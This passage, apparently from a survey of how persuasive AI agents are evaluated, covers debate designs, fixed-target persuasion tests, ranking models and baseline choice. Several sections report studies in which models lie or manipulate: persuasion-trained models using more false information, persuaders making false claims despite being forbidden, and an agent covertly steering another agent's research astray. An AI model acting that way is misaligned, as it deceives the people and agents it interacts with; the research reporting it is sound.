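TreeDebater's lead was much smaller with DeepSeek, partly because on four of the seven motions the same side won both debates, whichever system argued it. The winning side was against the motion in three of these and for it in the fourth. The researchers suspect that when both sides argue reasonably well, listeners rely more on their own beliefs about the motion. Each system won once and lost once on each of the four motions, so only the other three could separate them. The 40% and 30% figures are therefore weak evidence that the two systems are nearly equal.

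Listeners' ratings of the DeepSeek speeches were also mixed. They rated TreeDebater's openings slightly higher than the baseline's (3.87 to 3.73 out of 5), but rated its rebuttals lower (3.71 to 3.81) and its closing speeches lower (3.38 to 3.57). TreeDebater's DeepSeek speeches had a larger lead in the frozen debates, averaging 4.01 to the baseline's 3.47, but this advantage in single speeches did not carry over to every stage of a full debate.

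A full debate shows how well a system plans, responds and recovers, but it makes the cause of a win harder to identify. The two systems give different speeches from the start, and an early failure can affect the rest of the debate. Wang and colleagues found that weak early speeches by the Gemini baseline made listeners more critical of its later ones. Full debates also take more of each listener's time, and swapping sides doubles the number of debates needed. A team can test particular speeches more precisely with frozen debates, but needs full debates to find out whether better speeches add up to a better performance.

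Comparing votes before and after a debate is also different from asking who won. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model debated human experts, and five people rated each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time. Raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they named as the winner, whether that was the model or a human. Raters may have chosen the side that persuaded them, or choosing a winner may have made its position more attractive. In either case, a rater's change of opinion and their verdict are not independent evidence.

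### When a model argues against its own view

Swapping sides makes agents defend positions they would not choose. Carro and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects who wins. They used moral and opinion questions without an agreed answer, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction.

The researchers first had four models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answer 300 questions five times each. They took each model's most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model's position changed, which left 145. Stable answers show a consistent preference for one side, though they don't prove that a model believes something as a person does.

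Every model then debated every other model on all 145 questions. In the debates with simultaneous arguments, each pair argued the question twice, swapping sides, and the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read the arguments in both orders. Six pairs, two assignments of sides and two orders gave 24 verdicts per question. Across these verdicts, o3 had a win rate of 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4. In the other three pairings, the stronger model's win rate was between 56% and 63%.

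To measure the effect of prior beliefs, the researchers treated each model as two separate debaters, one that argued for the model's own view and one that argued against it. They calculated a strength rating for each debater from its wins and losses. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own view. In the turn-taking debates, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were almost equally strong when defending their own views. Claude's overall rating was much lower than o3's because its performance dropped more when it argued the other side.

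A model's prior belief can distort a contest if one agent gets more chances to defend its own view. A fixed baseline is also easier to beat when it has to defend a position it rejects. Swapping sides prevents this imbalance when there are only two positions, because each agent then defends its own view half the time. But the average score then combines two abilities that may matter for different purposes. A team building a vaccination agent mainly needs to know how well the agent argues for something it already supports, while a team studying manipulation may care more about how well it argues for something it rejects.

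The judge's own opinion also affects the results. Across the 24 verdicts on a question, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the same position 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of which model defended it. If it always picked the same position, the two models in every pair would win equally often after swapping sides, so the differences between them come from the minority of verdicts for the other position. The judge may have favored one position partly because it was instructed to decide which position was right, as well as who made the more convincing case.

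It is hard to tell whether a model won because it argued better for a position it believed or because the judge agreed with that position. Most models would probably give the same answer to some of the questions, such as whether a student should search the internet for answers during an exam. A debater arguing against cheating would then be defending its own belief and also have the easier side. A clearer test would assign the same view to models that hold it and models that reject it, then compare how well they defend it.

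The problem would remain if debaters chose their own sides, because the contest would then partly measure how well an agent guesses what the judge already thinks. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge to a model as someone likely to disagree with it, and asked which position it wanted to defend. The models often abandoned their own view for one they expected the judge to like, but rarely did so without a description of the judge.

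GPT-5-chat also compared individual arguments that each debating model had written for and against its own view. GPT-5-chat wasn't told which were which, and it tended to rate the arguments against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though models won more debates when they defended their own view. The two results come from different judges with different instructions, so they don't directly contradict each other, but GPT-5-chat's ratings don't explain why models won more often on their own side.

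## What changes when the fixed agent is the one being persuaded?

In a fixed-target contest, each persuader's score is the share of conversations in which the target gives in. This is a success rate, though papers often call it a win rate. Nobody has to decide which of two conversations was better, which removes one source of error, but the score depends heavily on how easily the chosen target gives in.

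A single pairing can't show whether the persuader is good or the target is easy to persuade. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one model try to convince another of a false answer to a factual question. They defined the persuader's ability as the share of attempts that worked, and the target's resistance as one minus that share. If the target accepts 40% of the false answers, the persuader scores 0.4 and the target 0.6. Both scores come from the same measurement, so the persuader may be weak or the target may be stubborn.

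When every persuader faces the same target, differences between their scores cannot come from differences between targets. In three of the nine published tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, the tested model had originally played the target as well, so a model that was hard to persuade would have looked like a poor persuader. They removed this problem by using the same target for every model.

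### How MakeMeSay decides a win

In MakeMeSay, the game with the secret codeword, the persuader has 15 rounds, and each side writes one message per round. Afterwards the researchers ask the target to guess the codeword, and GPT-4o judges whether the target identified it. The persuader wins only if the target said the codeword before the persuader did and then failed to identify it.

Suppose the codeword is "umbrella". The persuader describes a walk in the rain and asks what the target would take along. The persuader wins if the target answers "an umbrella" and later guesses that the codeword was "weather", but not if it guesses "umbrella".

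Dementaviciute and colleagues had each persuader play once with each of 50 codewords and divided its wins by 50 to get its score, so one game is worth two percentage points. A game counts as zero if it runs out of rounds, if the persuader says the word first, or if the target sees through the trick. A persuader that was caught every time therefore gets the same score as one that never got the target near the word.

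Refusals also count as zero. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 50 games and came last, although it was among the top two models on four of the five tests that didn't require manipulation. Its zero shows how the model behaves when asked to play, which matters to a team deciding whether to release it, but doesn't measure how well the model could play if it didn't refuse.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) scores the same game by a different rule. Its "hit rate" counts every game in which the target says the codeword before learning what the task was. If the target says "umbrella" and then correctly guesses that it was the codeword, the persuader gets a hit, but not a win under the other rule. The hit rate will usually be higher than the win rate for the same conversations, so the two don't belong in one ranking.

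Both rules also leave out how often two persuaders tie on a codeword. Suppose A succeeds with 30 of the 50 codewords and B with 25. B's 25 may all be among A's 30, in which case A did better on five codewords, B on none, and they tied on 45. Or their successes may overlap on only five codewords, so that A did better on 25, B on 20, and they tied on five. The totals are the same in both cases, so only the results for each codeword show whether A succeeded with the same codewords as B plus a few more, or with mostly different ones.

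### Easy targets and difficult ones

A target that yields to nearly everyone or to no one can't show which persuader is best. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran a test in which the persuader makes a harmless request, and their target accepted almost every request until they instructed it to resist.

In *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) tried to make simulated targets harder to persuade by giving them reasons for their views. They created 1,000 fictional people, five for each of 200 topics, and linked each person's opinions to past experiences. In their example, two people find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, while the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. The promise of a better tent may persuade the first but gives the second no reason to go.

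The researchers compared three ways of persuading these targets. In Direct, the persuader just writes a reply. In Meta, it first infers what the target believes and wants. In Strategic, it keeps estimating the target's position and adjusts its arguments. DeepSeek wrote all the persuaders' messages, and three other models each took a turn as both the target and the judge of success. The researchers ran the same tests on the older collections CToMPersu, DailyPersuasion and INSPIRED, which contains conversations about film recommendations. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

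| Target and judge | Method | CToMPersu | DailyPersuasion | INSPIRED | A Thousand Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Direct | 80.0 | 78.1 | 99.3 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek | Meta | 81.0 | 78.4 | 98.7 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek | Strategic | 91.8 | 89.1 | 100.0 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | Direct | 65.1 | 67.8 | 78.8 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | Meta | 64.5 | 66.1 | 75.4 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | Strategic | 89.4 | 89.5 | 81.8 | 48.9 |
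| Qwen3.6-35B | Direct | 72.1 | 75.9 | 85.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Meta | 72.3 | 73.3 | 93.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strategic | 80.6 | 86.2 | 87.9 | 10.0 |

With DeepSeek in every role, the Strategic method succeeded with 37.4% of the new targets and 89% to 100% of the older ones. The targets' personal histories may not explain the whole gap, because each collection used its own instructions and definition of success. *A Thousand Faces* requires the target to accept explicitly, with no condition left unmet, so someone who agrees to go camping if a friend does the cooking does not yet count as persuaded.

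The ranking of the methods was more stable than their success rates. On the new targets, Strategic came first, Meta second and Direct third with all three models. On the older collections, Strategic came first in eight of nine comparisons, but Meta beat Direct in only four. The methods barely differed on INSPIRED when DeepSeek played the target, because even the weakest succeeded almost 99% of the time. With Qwen in the new test, all three methods had similarly low success rates.

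Changing the target model often affected the success rate more than changing the method did. The Direct method succeeded with 25.2% of the new targets when GPT-5 nano played them, while the best method succeeded with only 10.0% when Qwen played them. Because the judge changed along with the target, Qwen may have been harder to persuade, a stricter judge, or both.

### When the same tactics help against one target and fail against another

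A stubborn target lowers every persuader's score, but a target can also change whether a tactic works. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested this with two agents that had to agree on a meeting time for their users. The persuader scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an inconvenient one or no agreement within 12 turns. The researchers told the persuader to negotiate fairly in the control runs and to use persuasion to get its preferred slot in the others. Six persuader models each faced three target models, with 100 runs per pair under each set of instructions.

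The persuasion instructions raised the share of runs that ended in the preferred slot from 2.7% to 36.3%. However, 34.9% of runs ended with no meeting, and the average score hardly changed. An agent that always accepts the acceptable slot averages 0.5, and so does an agent that holds out for its preferred slot, gets it half the time and otherwise gets no meeting. If only preferred slots had counted as wins, the instructions would have appeared to improve results thirteenfold.

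Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target in most of the breakdowns. It tended to offer a compromise, which the persuader then turned down. The persuasion instructions lowered the persuader's score in five of the six pairs with this target, but raised it in seven of the 12 pairs with the other two, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini. A team that tested only one target could have concluded that the instructions worked or that they backfired, depending on which target it chose.

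The persuader mattered more in another of the study's tasks. Two agents did research side by side, and one secretly tried to steer the other in an unproductive direction. A grader judged whether the target's research had moved substantially that way. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast had large effects on at least two of their three targets, while four other models had little or no detectable effect on any.

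### Separating persuasiveness from susceptibility

If every persuader meets several targets, and every target meets several persuaders, researchers can estimate both how persuasive the persuaders are and how easily the targets are persuaded. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) paired each of five models as persuader with each of the five as target, for 25 pairings. They measured a model's effectiveness by its average result as a persuader across all targets, and its susceptibility by the average result of the persuaders it faced as a target.

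In the longer version of the test, the target first states its view of a claim and rates its agreement from 1 to 5. The persuader then has up to four chances to argue for the claim, and the target gives a final rating. Targets start from different ratings, so the researchers divide each change by the largest change that was possible in the same direction:

normalized rise = (final rating − first rating) ÷ (5 − first rating)

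A target that moves from 2 to 4 contributes 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. One that moves from 4 to 5 contributes 1, because it moved as far as it could. When agreement falls, the denominator is the distance from the first rating down to 1, and the result is negative. Without this correction, a persuader would get a low score because its targets already mostly agreed.

Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were about equally effective persuaders, and both outperformed Claude 3 Haiku by about 30%. As a target, though, GPT-4o resisted false claims over 50% more than Llama did. Effectiveness changed little between matters of opinion and false claims, but susceptibility changed a lot. On matters of opinion, GPT-4o gave in more than the smaller GPT-4o mini in the longer conversations, and Claude 3 Haiku was the most susceptible.

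These results depend on the targets' own ratings, which can be wrong when two models talk to each other. A strong target sometimes convinced a weaker persuader of its position, then reported agreeing with the persuader even though the target's view had not changed. Agreement dropped when the researchers repeated the original claim and asked for a final decision, but some confusion remained. In one case, Llama 70B fully supported the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach, saying it could be a useful joke for teaching children about nutrition. A separate judge model classed that answer as neutral.

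Such cases were a minority. The judge's reading of the final message matched the target's rating in 95% of the dialogues about opinions and 87% of those about false claims. These figures don't measure whether a simulated target responds as a person would.

A target with fixed settings may not give fixed opinions. When Bozdag and colleagues asked each model for the same rating five times without any persuasion, Llama 3.1 8B's answers had a standard deviation of 0.49 points, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 for the other four models. Part of any change measured in such a target may therefore be ordinary variation between its answers.

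### How much of the outcome each side decides

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) measures the two sides' influence with a larger crossed design, in which fifteen agents played one another as both persuader and target over 1,049 games. The target had $100 and was told to keep as much as possible, though it could donate if that seemed reasonable. The persuader had up to ten turns to raise money for a cause. Targets won 83.2% of the games and persuaders 14.2%. The other 27 games were ties in which the target donated exactly $50. Scoring only whether the target donated would have hidden these ties.

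The researchers estimated that the choice of target model explained 47% of the variance in the amounts handed over, while the choice of persuader model explained 2%. Replacing the target could change the average share of the money handed over by as much as 84 percentage points, compared with 25 for replacing the persuader.

Five of the fifteen agents were unusual and widened this gap. Three gave away less than 2% on average as targets, and the other two, which the researchers had trained on persuasive dialogues, were very easy targets. Without these five, the target still explained 22% and the persuader 4%. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) had already found, in dialogues about moral dilemmas, that models differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others.

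The fifteen persuaders might simply have written similar messages, so Sadab and colleagues also varied the appeal. The persuader spoke for one identifiable person in half of the games and for a group in crisis in the other half. Persuaders named an individual in 80% of their messages when speaking for one person and 44% when speaking for a group, but they raised almost the same share of the money (19.8% and 22.0%). The targets' first replies were a better guide to the outcome, since targets that usually refused the opening request tended to lose the least over the whole game.

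These figures are a strong reason to keep the target fixed when comparing persuaders, since a change of target could easily outweigh the differences between them. A poorly chosen target could also hide those differences. Grok 4.1 Fast gave away 0.0% on average, so all the persuaders would have tied if it had been the only target.

Even a target that sometimes pays may favor particular persuaders. In a second analysis, specific pairings of persuader and target accounted for an estimated 3.0% of the variance, slightly more than the 2.1% from overall differences between persuaders. So the best persuader against one target may not be the best against another. When Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two of their tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target, the new rankings of the fifteen persuaders resembled the old ones, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.83 (1 would mean an identical order).

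### Training a persuader against one target

A fixed target is convenient for training as well as testing, because a developer can reward the persuader each time the target yields. But the persuader may learn the weaknesses of that one model. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained a persuader against Qwen3-14B, which accepted its proposals 52% of the time. Among two targets not used in training, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted them 75% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted them 45% of the time.

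The trained persuader beat every persuader that relied on instructions alone, with all three targets, so it had learned something that carried over between targets. But the success rate alone is a poor guide to how much training helped. The 75% success rate with GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't show that training helped more there than with Qwen, since GPT-5.6 Luna may just agree more readily. To measure the benefit of training, a team needs to test the same persuader on each target before and after it is trained.

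Sadab and colleagues trained a small model to imitate other models, once as a persuader and once as a target, and then tested every pairing of trained and untrained persuaders and targets. The table shows the average share of the $100 that the target handed over.

| | Untrained target | Target trained on agents that never lost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained persuader | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained persuader | 99.0% | 2.1% |

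Training the persuader added 8.4 percentage points against the easy target and 2.1 against the resistant one. Training the target cut the untrained persuader's result from 90.6% to 0%. Testing the trained persuader against only one target would be misleading, because it looks nearly unbeatable against the easy target and useless against the resistant one.

Training a model to persuade can also make it easier to persuade. Sadab and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 dialogues in which it always played the persuader and almost never saw anyone decline a request. When it later held the money, it gave away 83.5%, compared with 12.4% before training. A tournament that added up its results in both roles would mix the effect of training on how well it persuades with the effect on how well it resists persuasion.

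The target can also influence which tactics a persuader learns. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for shifting a target's beliefs. After training, the models used false information and misrepresentation much more often, especially when the target was harder to persuade. A rising success rate against a target that is harder to persuade may come from more lying. Models can also make false claims without special training. In tasks where an agent sought a reviewer's approval, Smith and colleagues forbade the persuader to make things up, but 57% of its conversations still contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% when it had no instructions to persuade.

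### When the targets can fight back

The targets in these tests can only talk, yield or refuse. In a social deduction game, the players being persuaded have their own goals and can vote the persuader out. *Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025) compares eight language models over 640 such games, modeled on the video game Among Us.

In each game, four crewmates and one impostor moved around a map of 14 locations. The impostor tried to eliminate the crewmates without getting caught. When someone reported a body, the players discussed what they had seen and voted on whom to remove. The crewmates won by completing a set of tasks, voting out the impostor or surviving for 40 rounds. The impostor won once only one crewmate was left. Every model played 20 games against each of the others, half of them as the impostor, and ten against itself.

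Crewmates won 60.6% of the games. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the most wins overall and was the best impostor, winning 41 of its 80 games in that role. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best crewmate, with 64 wins out of 80, and wrote far less than any other model. GPT-4o had the fewest wins.

Many of these results had little to do with persuasion. As impostor, GPT-4o spent 76% of its rounds pretending to do tasks, compared with 28% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4o's games often reached the round limit, which gave the crewmates the win. It could have deflected every accusation and still lost, because it didn't eliminate enough players in time. Crewmates could also win by finishing their tasks, without persuading anyone.

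Impostors also gave themselves away by mistake in 31 games, 23 of which involved Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One player, Dave, began a message with "As Dave the impostor" before offering an alibi about making coffee, and the others voted him out. Crewmates openly noticed the slip in only eight of the 31 games.

Players who used more persuasive phrases won less often (a correlation of −0.24). This doesn't show that persuasion hurts, because a player under suspicion has more reason to argue, and impostors, who lost more often, also talked differently from crewmates. But it makes a model's place in the final table a poor measure of how persuasive it was. Each model's score also depends on which other models are playing, which is why Dementaviciute and colleagues left tournaments of this kind out of their comparison.

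## How much does the choice of baseline matter?

An agent's result against a fixed baseline doesn't depend on which other agents take part, unlike a tournament score. A fixed baseline also needs far fewer comparisons. Testing 10 agents on 100 scenarios takes 1,000 comparisons with a baseline, while comparing every agent with every other takes 4,500. For 40 agents, the figures are 4,000 and 78,000, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

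If the team builds another agent a year later, it needs only 100 more comparisons to rank the new agent against the earlier ones. The team must still be able to run the baseline and must use the same scenarios and judge.

Every result depends on one opponent, the baseline. If it is badly chosen, agents that differ in skill may score about the same or even rank in the wrong order.

### Turning win rates into strengths

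To compare two agents that have only met the baseline, researchers need a rule for predicting how they would do against each other. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each agent one strength number. If agent A has strength a and agent B has strength b, then:

probability that A beats B = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Only the difference between the two agents' strengths matters. If their strengths are equal, each agent wins half the time. A computer program finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded results.

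The rule is easier to use with odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. An agent that wins 60% of the time has odds of 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's odds against C equal A's odds against B multiplied by B's odds against C. If A beats B and B beats C 60% of the time each, A's odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a 69% chance of winning.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same model on a different scale:

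probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A rating lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and 400 points means 91%. If the ratings are updated after each result, the final ratings depend partly on the order of the results. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) note in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that updating after each vote proved too noisy for ranking models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The site instead fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once.

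### When the baseline is too weak or too strong

Suppose agent A beats a weak baseline in 97% of scenarios and agent B beats it in 95%. These win rates look almost the same, but A's odds of beating the baseline are 97 ÷ 3 = 32.3, while B's are 95 ÷ 5 = 19. The model therefore puts A's odds of beating B at 32.3 ÷ 19 = 1.7, which means it predicts that A would win 63% of their direct contests. This is a 92-point lead on the Elo scale.

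This problem is called saturation. Nearly all the scenarios produce the same result for both agents, so they provide little evidence about which is better. Against a baseline as strong as B, B would win 50% of the time and A 63%, a gap of 13 points instead of two. A baseline that is far too strong also hides the difference. If B beat it only 3% of the time, A would beat it 5%.

The formula can't recover the lost information. A leads B by two wins in 100 scenarios. If one scenario had gone differently for each agent, the formula might have predicted an even contest (96 wins each) or that A would win 76% of the time (98 wins to 94).

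### When another baseline gives another ranking

Saturation makes a ranking less clear, but changing the baseline can also reverse it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The table shows the agents' scores with each agent as the baseline, counting an agent's score against itself as 50%.

| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
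| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C, A, B |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

With B as the baseline, A finishes 20 points ahead of C, although C usually beats A. This pattern, in which A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C, is called non-transitivity. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent it, and predicted 69% for A against C when the true figure here is 40%. If the model were fitted to all three contests, it would give the agents equal strengths. Equal strengths summarize their overall records fairly, but they wrongly imply a 50% win rate for every pairing.

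A cycle like this can arise even when the judge is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three systems, each of which produces one of three numbers at random. The first picks from 2, 4 and 9; the second from 1, 6 and 8; and the third from 3, 5 and 7. If the numbers stand for the quality of a reply and the judge always picks the higher one, the first system beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible match-ups. All three have the same average quality, but they form a cycle because their good and bad replies are spread differently.

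The choice of baseline can also change a ranking when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B 52% of the time, A beats C 65% of the time, and B beats C 67% of the time. The direct contests give a consistent order of A, B, C, but a team using C as its baseline would rank B above A.

### A test with 20 chat models

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens. They compared 20 language models on the prompts of AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. GPT-4-Turbo is normally the test's fixed baseline, and in this study it was also the judge. It evaluated every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its preferences. They then ranked the models 20 times, using a different one as the baseline each time.

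Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models. There were no outright cycles in the models' overall win rates, so the rankings shifted because of smaller inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level against each other, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o won 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo won 72%. Small differences like this can swap the positions of two models of similar strength.

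Judging in both orders helped to prevent cycles. When Xu and colleagues used a single judgement with the answers in random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Inconsistent verdicts were common on individual prompts. The researchers picked four sets of three models and checked whether the judge's preferences among each set's answers were consistent with one another, counting near-even preferences as ties. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% of prompts for the set with the widest gaps in skill and on 8% for the set with the narrowest. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts for every set. Most of these inconsistencies cancel out over hundreds of prompts, but they are more likely to distort a persuasion test with 50 scenarios and closely matched agents.

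As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry model to combine the results. They compared the resulting rankings with the human rankings from Chatbot Arena using Kendall correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The tournament raised the correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%.

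With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so these figures mean that the fixed baseline disagreed with the human ranking on 17 pairs and the tournament on 13. That is a modest gain for ten times as many comparisons. Both figures include a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. Without it, the correlations were only 63.2% and 68.4%. The correction removed 18 of the fixed baseline's disagreements, and switching to the tournament removed only 4 more. A team with a limited budget may therefore gain more from correcting a known bias in its judge than from adding opponents. The tournament would probably help more if the original baseline were poor.

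### A cheaper tournament

In a full round-robin with 20 models, a new model has to play all 20. Xu and colleagues reduced this to five opponents with a method that borrows from Swiss-system chess tournaments, in which players face opponents with similar records.

The new model is first compared with a randomly chosen opponent on all the prompts. The program estimates the new model's strength from the result, then picks the untried opponent closest in strength. It repeats this after each contest. The number of opponents is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ranked models, rounded up, so a new model joining a list of 1,000 would need only ten. A contest between closely matched models gives more information than one with an opponent that almost always wins or loses, which is also why a middling baseline works well. The resulting rankings matched human preferences almost as well as those from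 a full round-robin, and better than those from the fixed baseline.

Debate researchers have used both designs. Carro and colleagues ran a complete round-robin of debates among four models and rated the models' strength with an Elo-style formula. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a Swiss-style tournament for a larger set of debating strategies, ranked by Elo after each generation. The savings from running fewer pairings matter more in debates than in side-by-side comparisons, because each new pair of debaters has to hold its own debates. In a side-by-side comparison, an agent writes its reply to a frozen scenario once, and a judge can compare that reply with any number of others.

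### Why a middling baseline works best

Don-Yehiya and colleagues accepted that many teams will keep using a fixed baseline and asked which one they should choose. They took 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard, a test of programming, mathematics and creative writing. Five judges each compared every pair of models on every prompt, producing over 850,000 judgements. They then used each model in turn as the only baseline and measured how closely the resulting ranking matched the ranking from all pairs.

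The best baselines came from the middle of the ranking and the worst from its two ends. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B gave a Kendall correlation of 0.957, meaning that five of the 231 model pairs were in the wrong order. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, gave 0.818, with 21 pairs in the wrong order, and was the worst baseline with all five judges. When the researchers repeated the test with 11 models on the AlpacaEval prompts, the worst baseline was the much older Falcon 40B, at 0.600.

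On any one scenario, a baseline separates two agents only if one beats it and the other does not. Suppose a team tests 20 agents, which form 190 pairs, and ignores ties. If ten agents beat the baseline and ten lose to it, the scenario separates 10 × 10 = 100 pairs. If only one agent beats it, the scenario separates 1 × 19 = 19 pairs. With o3 as the baseline, about 500 of the 750 prompts separated no pairs, because o3 beat every other model on them.

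The judges could also call a tie or distinguish a clear win from a slight one, which let a prompt separate more pairs. Even so, an average prompt separated only 45% of pairs with o3 as the baseline and 61% with the best choice, o3-mini. A reliable test therefore also needs more scenarios when the baseline is saturated.

The choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. When the judges compared all the pairs, the correlation between a judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.33 for the worst judge to 0.51 for the best, a difference of 0.18. With a single judge, the correlation was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best baseline than with the worst, depending on the judge. Developers often spend much longer choosing a judge than a baseline, and many pick the strongest available model as the baseline because it seems the most demanding test.

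A baseline is middling only relative to the agents in the test, so a team comparing only its best agents needs a stronger baseline than it would for a mixed group. It can find one with a small trial. Don-Yehiya and colleagues identified the least informative baselines with just ten prompts and a few models. Using several baselines also brought the ranking closer to the one from comparing all pairs, but it helped less than replacing the strongest model as the baseline with a randomly chosen one.

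### When the right baseline is obvious

A middling baseline is best for ranking many agents, but often a team only wants to know whether a new method beats the previous one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing the two directly in such cases. If a team has revised its vaccination agent, last month's version is the natural baseline, even if the new version beats it 97% of the time. That result would show that the agent had improved, but not how it compares with a third agent that was also tested against last month's version.

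They also advise against using an outside baseline for three agents or fewer. Three agents form three pairs, so comparing them directly takes three judgements per scenario, the same as comparing each with an outside baseline. For larger groups, a team can still skip the full ranking and test only the pairs it cares about, such as a new method against the standard one and a cheaper version against the full one.

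### Whether persuasive agents form cycles

Both studies used general chat tasks, such as writing code, finding information and solving puzzles, and their judges picked the better answer rather than the more persuasive one. The arithmetic of saturation applies to any contest with a fixed baseline, but persuasion could be much more or less non-transitive than these tasks, because what works may depend on the opponent or the audience.

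Single arguments are the best-studied case. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) asked people which of two arguments for the same position most others would prefer. They had all three comparisons for 892 sets of three arguments, and the majority's choices were transitive in 96.2% of them. Coin flips would have given 75%, since only two of the eight possible outcomes form a cycle. But they had only paired arguments whose separate quality scores differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left out the close contests where cycles are most likely.

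Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, did include close contests. They collected about 17,000 comparisons on 32 topics, pairing every sampled argument on a topic with every other. They built a ranking for each topic by adding one comparison at a time and leaving out any that would complete a cycle. When they excluded verdicts of "equally convincing", they left out an average of 35 comparisons per topic, about one in 11 of those remaining. When they included those verdicts, they left out an average of 132. They conclude that convincingness behaves like a strict ranking if people can't call a tie. This is only approximately true because some comparisons didn't fit, though careless annotators may account for many of those.

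These results are about written arguments, which can't adapt to an opponent as an agent can. Robinson and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry models to results from their persuasion debates, but they caution that persuasiveness may depend on the topic, the opponent or the context. A single strength score would hide any such dependence. Many pairs of their 22 debaters also never met, so the model could only estimate how those debates would have gone.

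*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. In its game, the persuader knows the facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and decides what to reveal, omit or exaggerate. The target can check a few claims at a cost, then must estimate all the facts. The persuader generally earns more when the estimates are flattering. Five models played both roles, with 90 games for each pairing at each of two levels of complexity.

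With 12 facts to estimate, one pairing was stable, meaning neither side could have done better by switching to another model. Kimi K2 Thinking was the best persuader against Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini was the best target against Kimi. With 24 facts, no pairing was stable. Grok 4.1 Fast was the best persuader against GPT-5 mini, but Gemini was the best target against Grok. Kimi was the best persuader against Gemini, but GPT-5 mini was the best target against Kimi.

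Mahmud and colleagues call this explicit evidence of non-transitivity. It shows that the order of two persuaders can reverse when the target changes, a risk that Sadab and colleagues' games had already suggested. It doesn't show three persuaders beating one another in a circle, because the persuaders never competed head to head. Grok and Kimi also had similar average scores as persuaders (0.54 and 0.52), so chance may have contributed to the reversal.

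Cycles among persuasive agents are therefore plausible, but these studies don't show how common they are in debates or side-by-side comparisons. A team can check its own agents by testing them against a second baseline. If two agents switch rank order, the team should compare them directly before calling either better.

### Baselines with weak instructions

A baseline includes its instructions, so using a famous model doesn't guarantee a strong opponent. For example, Nozue and colleagues' main agent won much more often against the baseline with simple instructions than against the other baseline, although both baselines used the same model.

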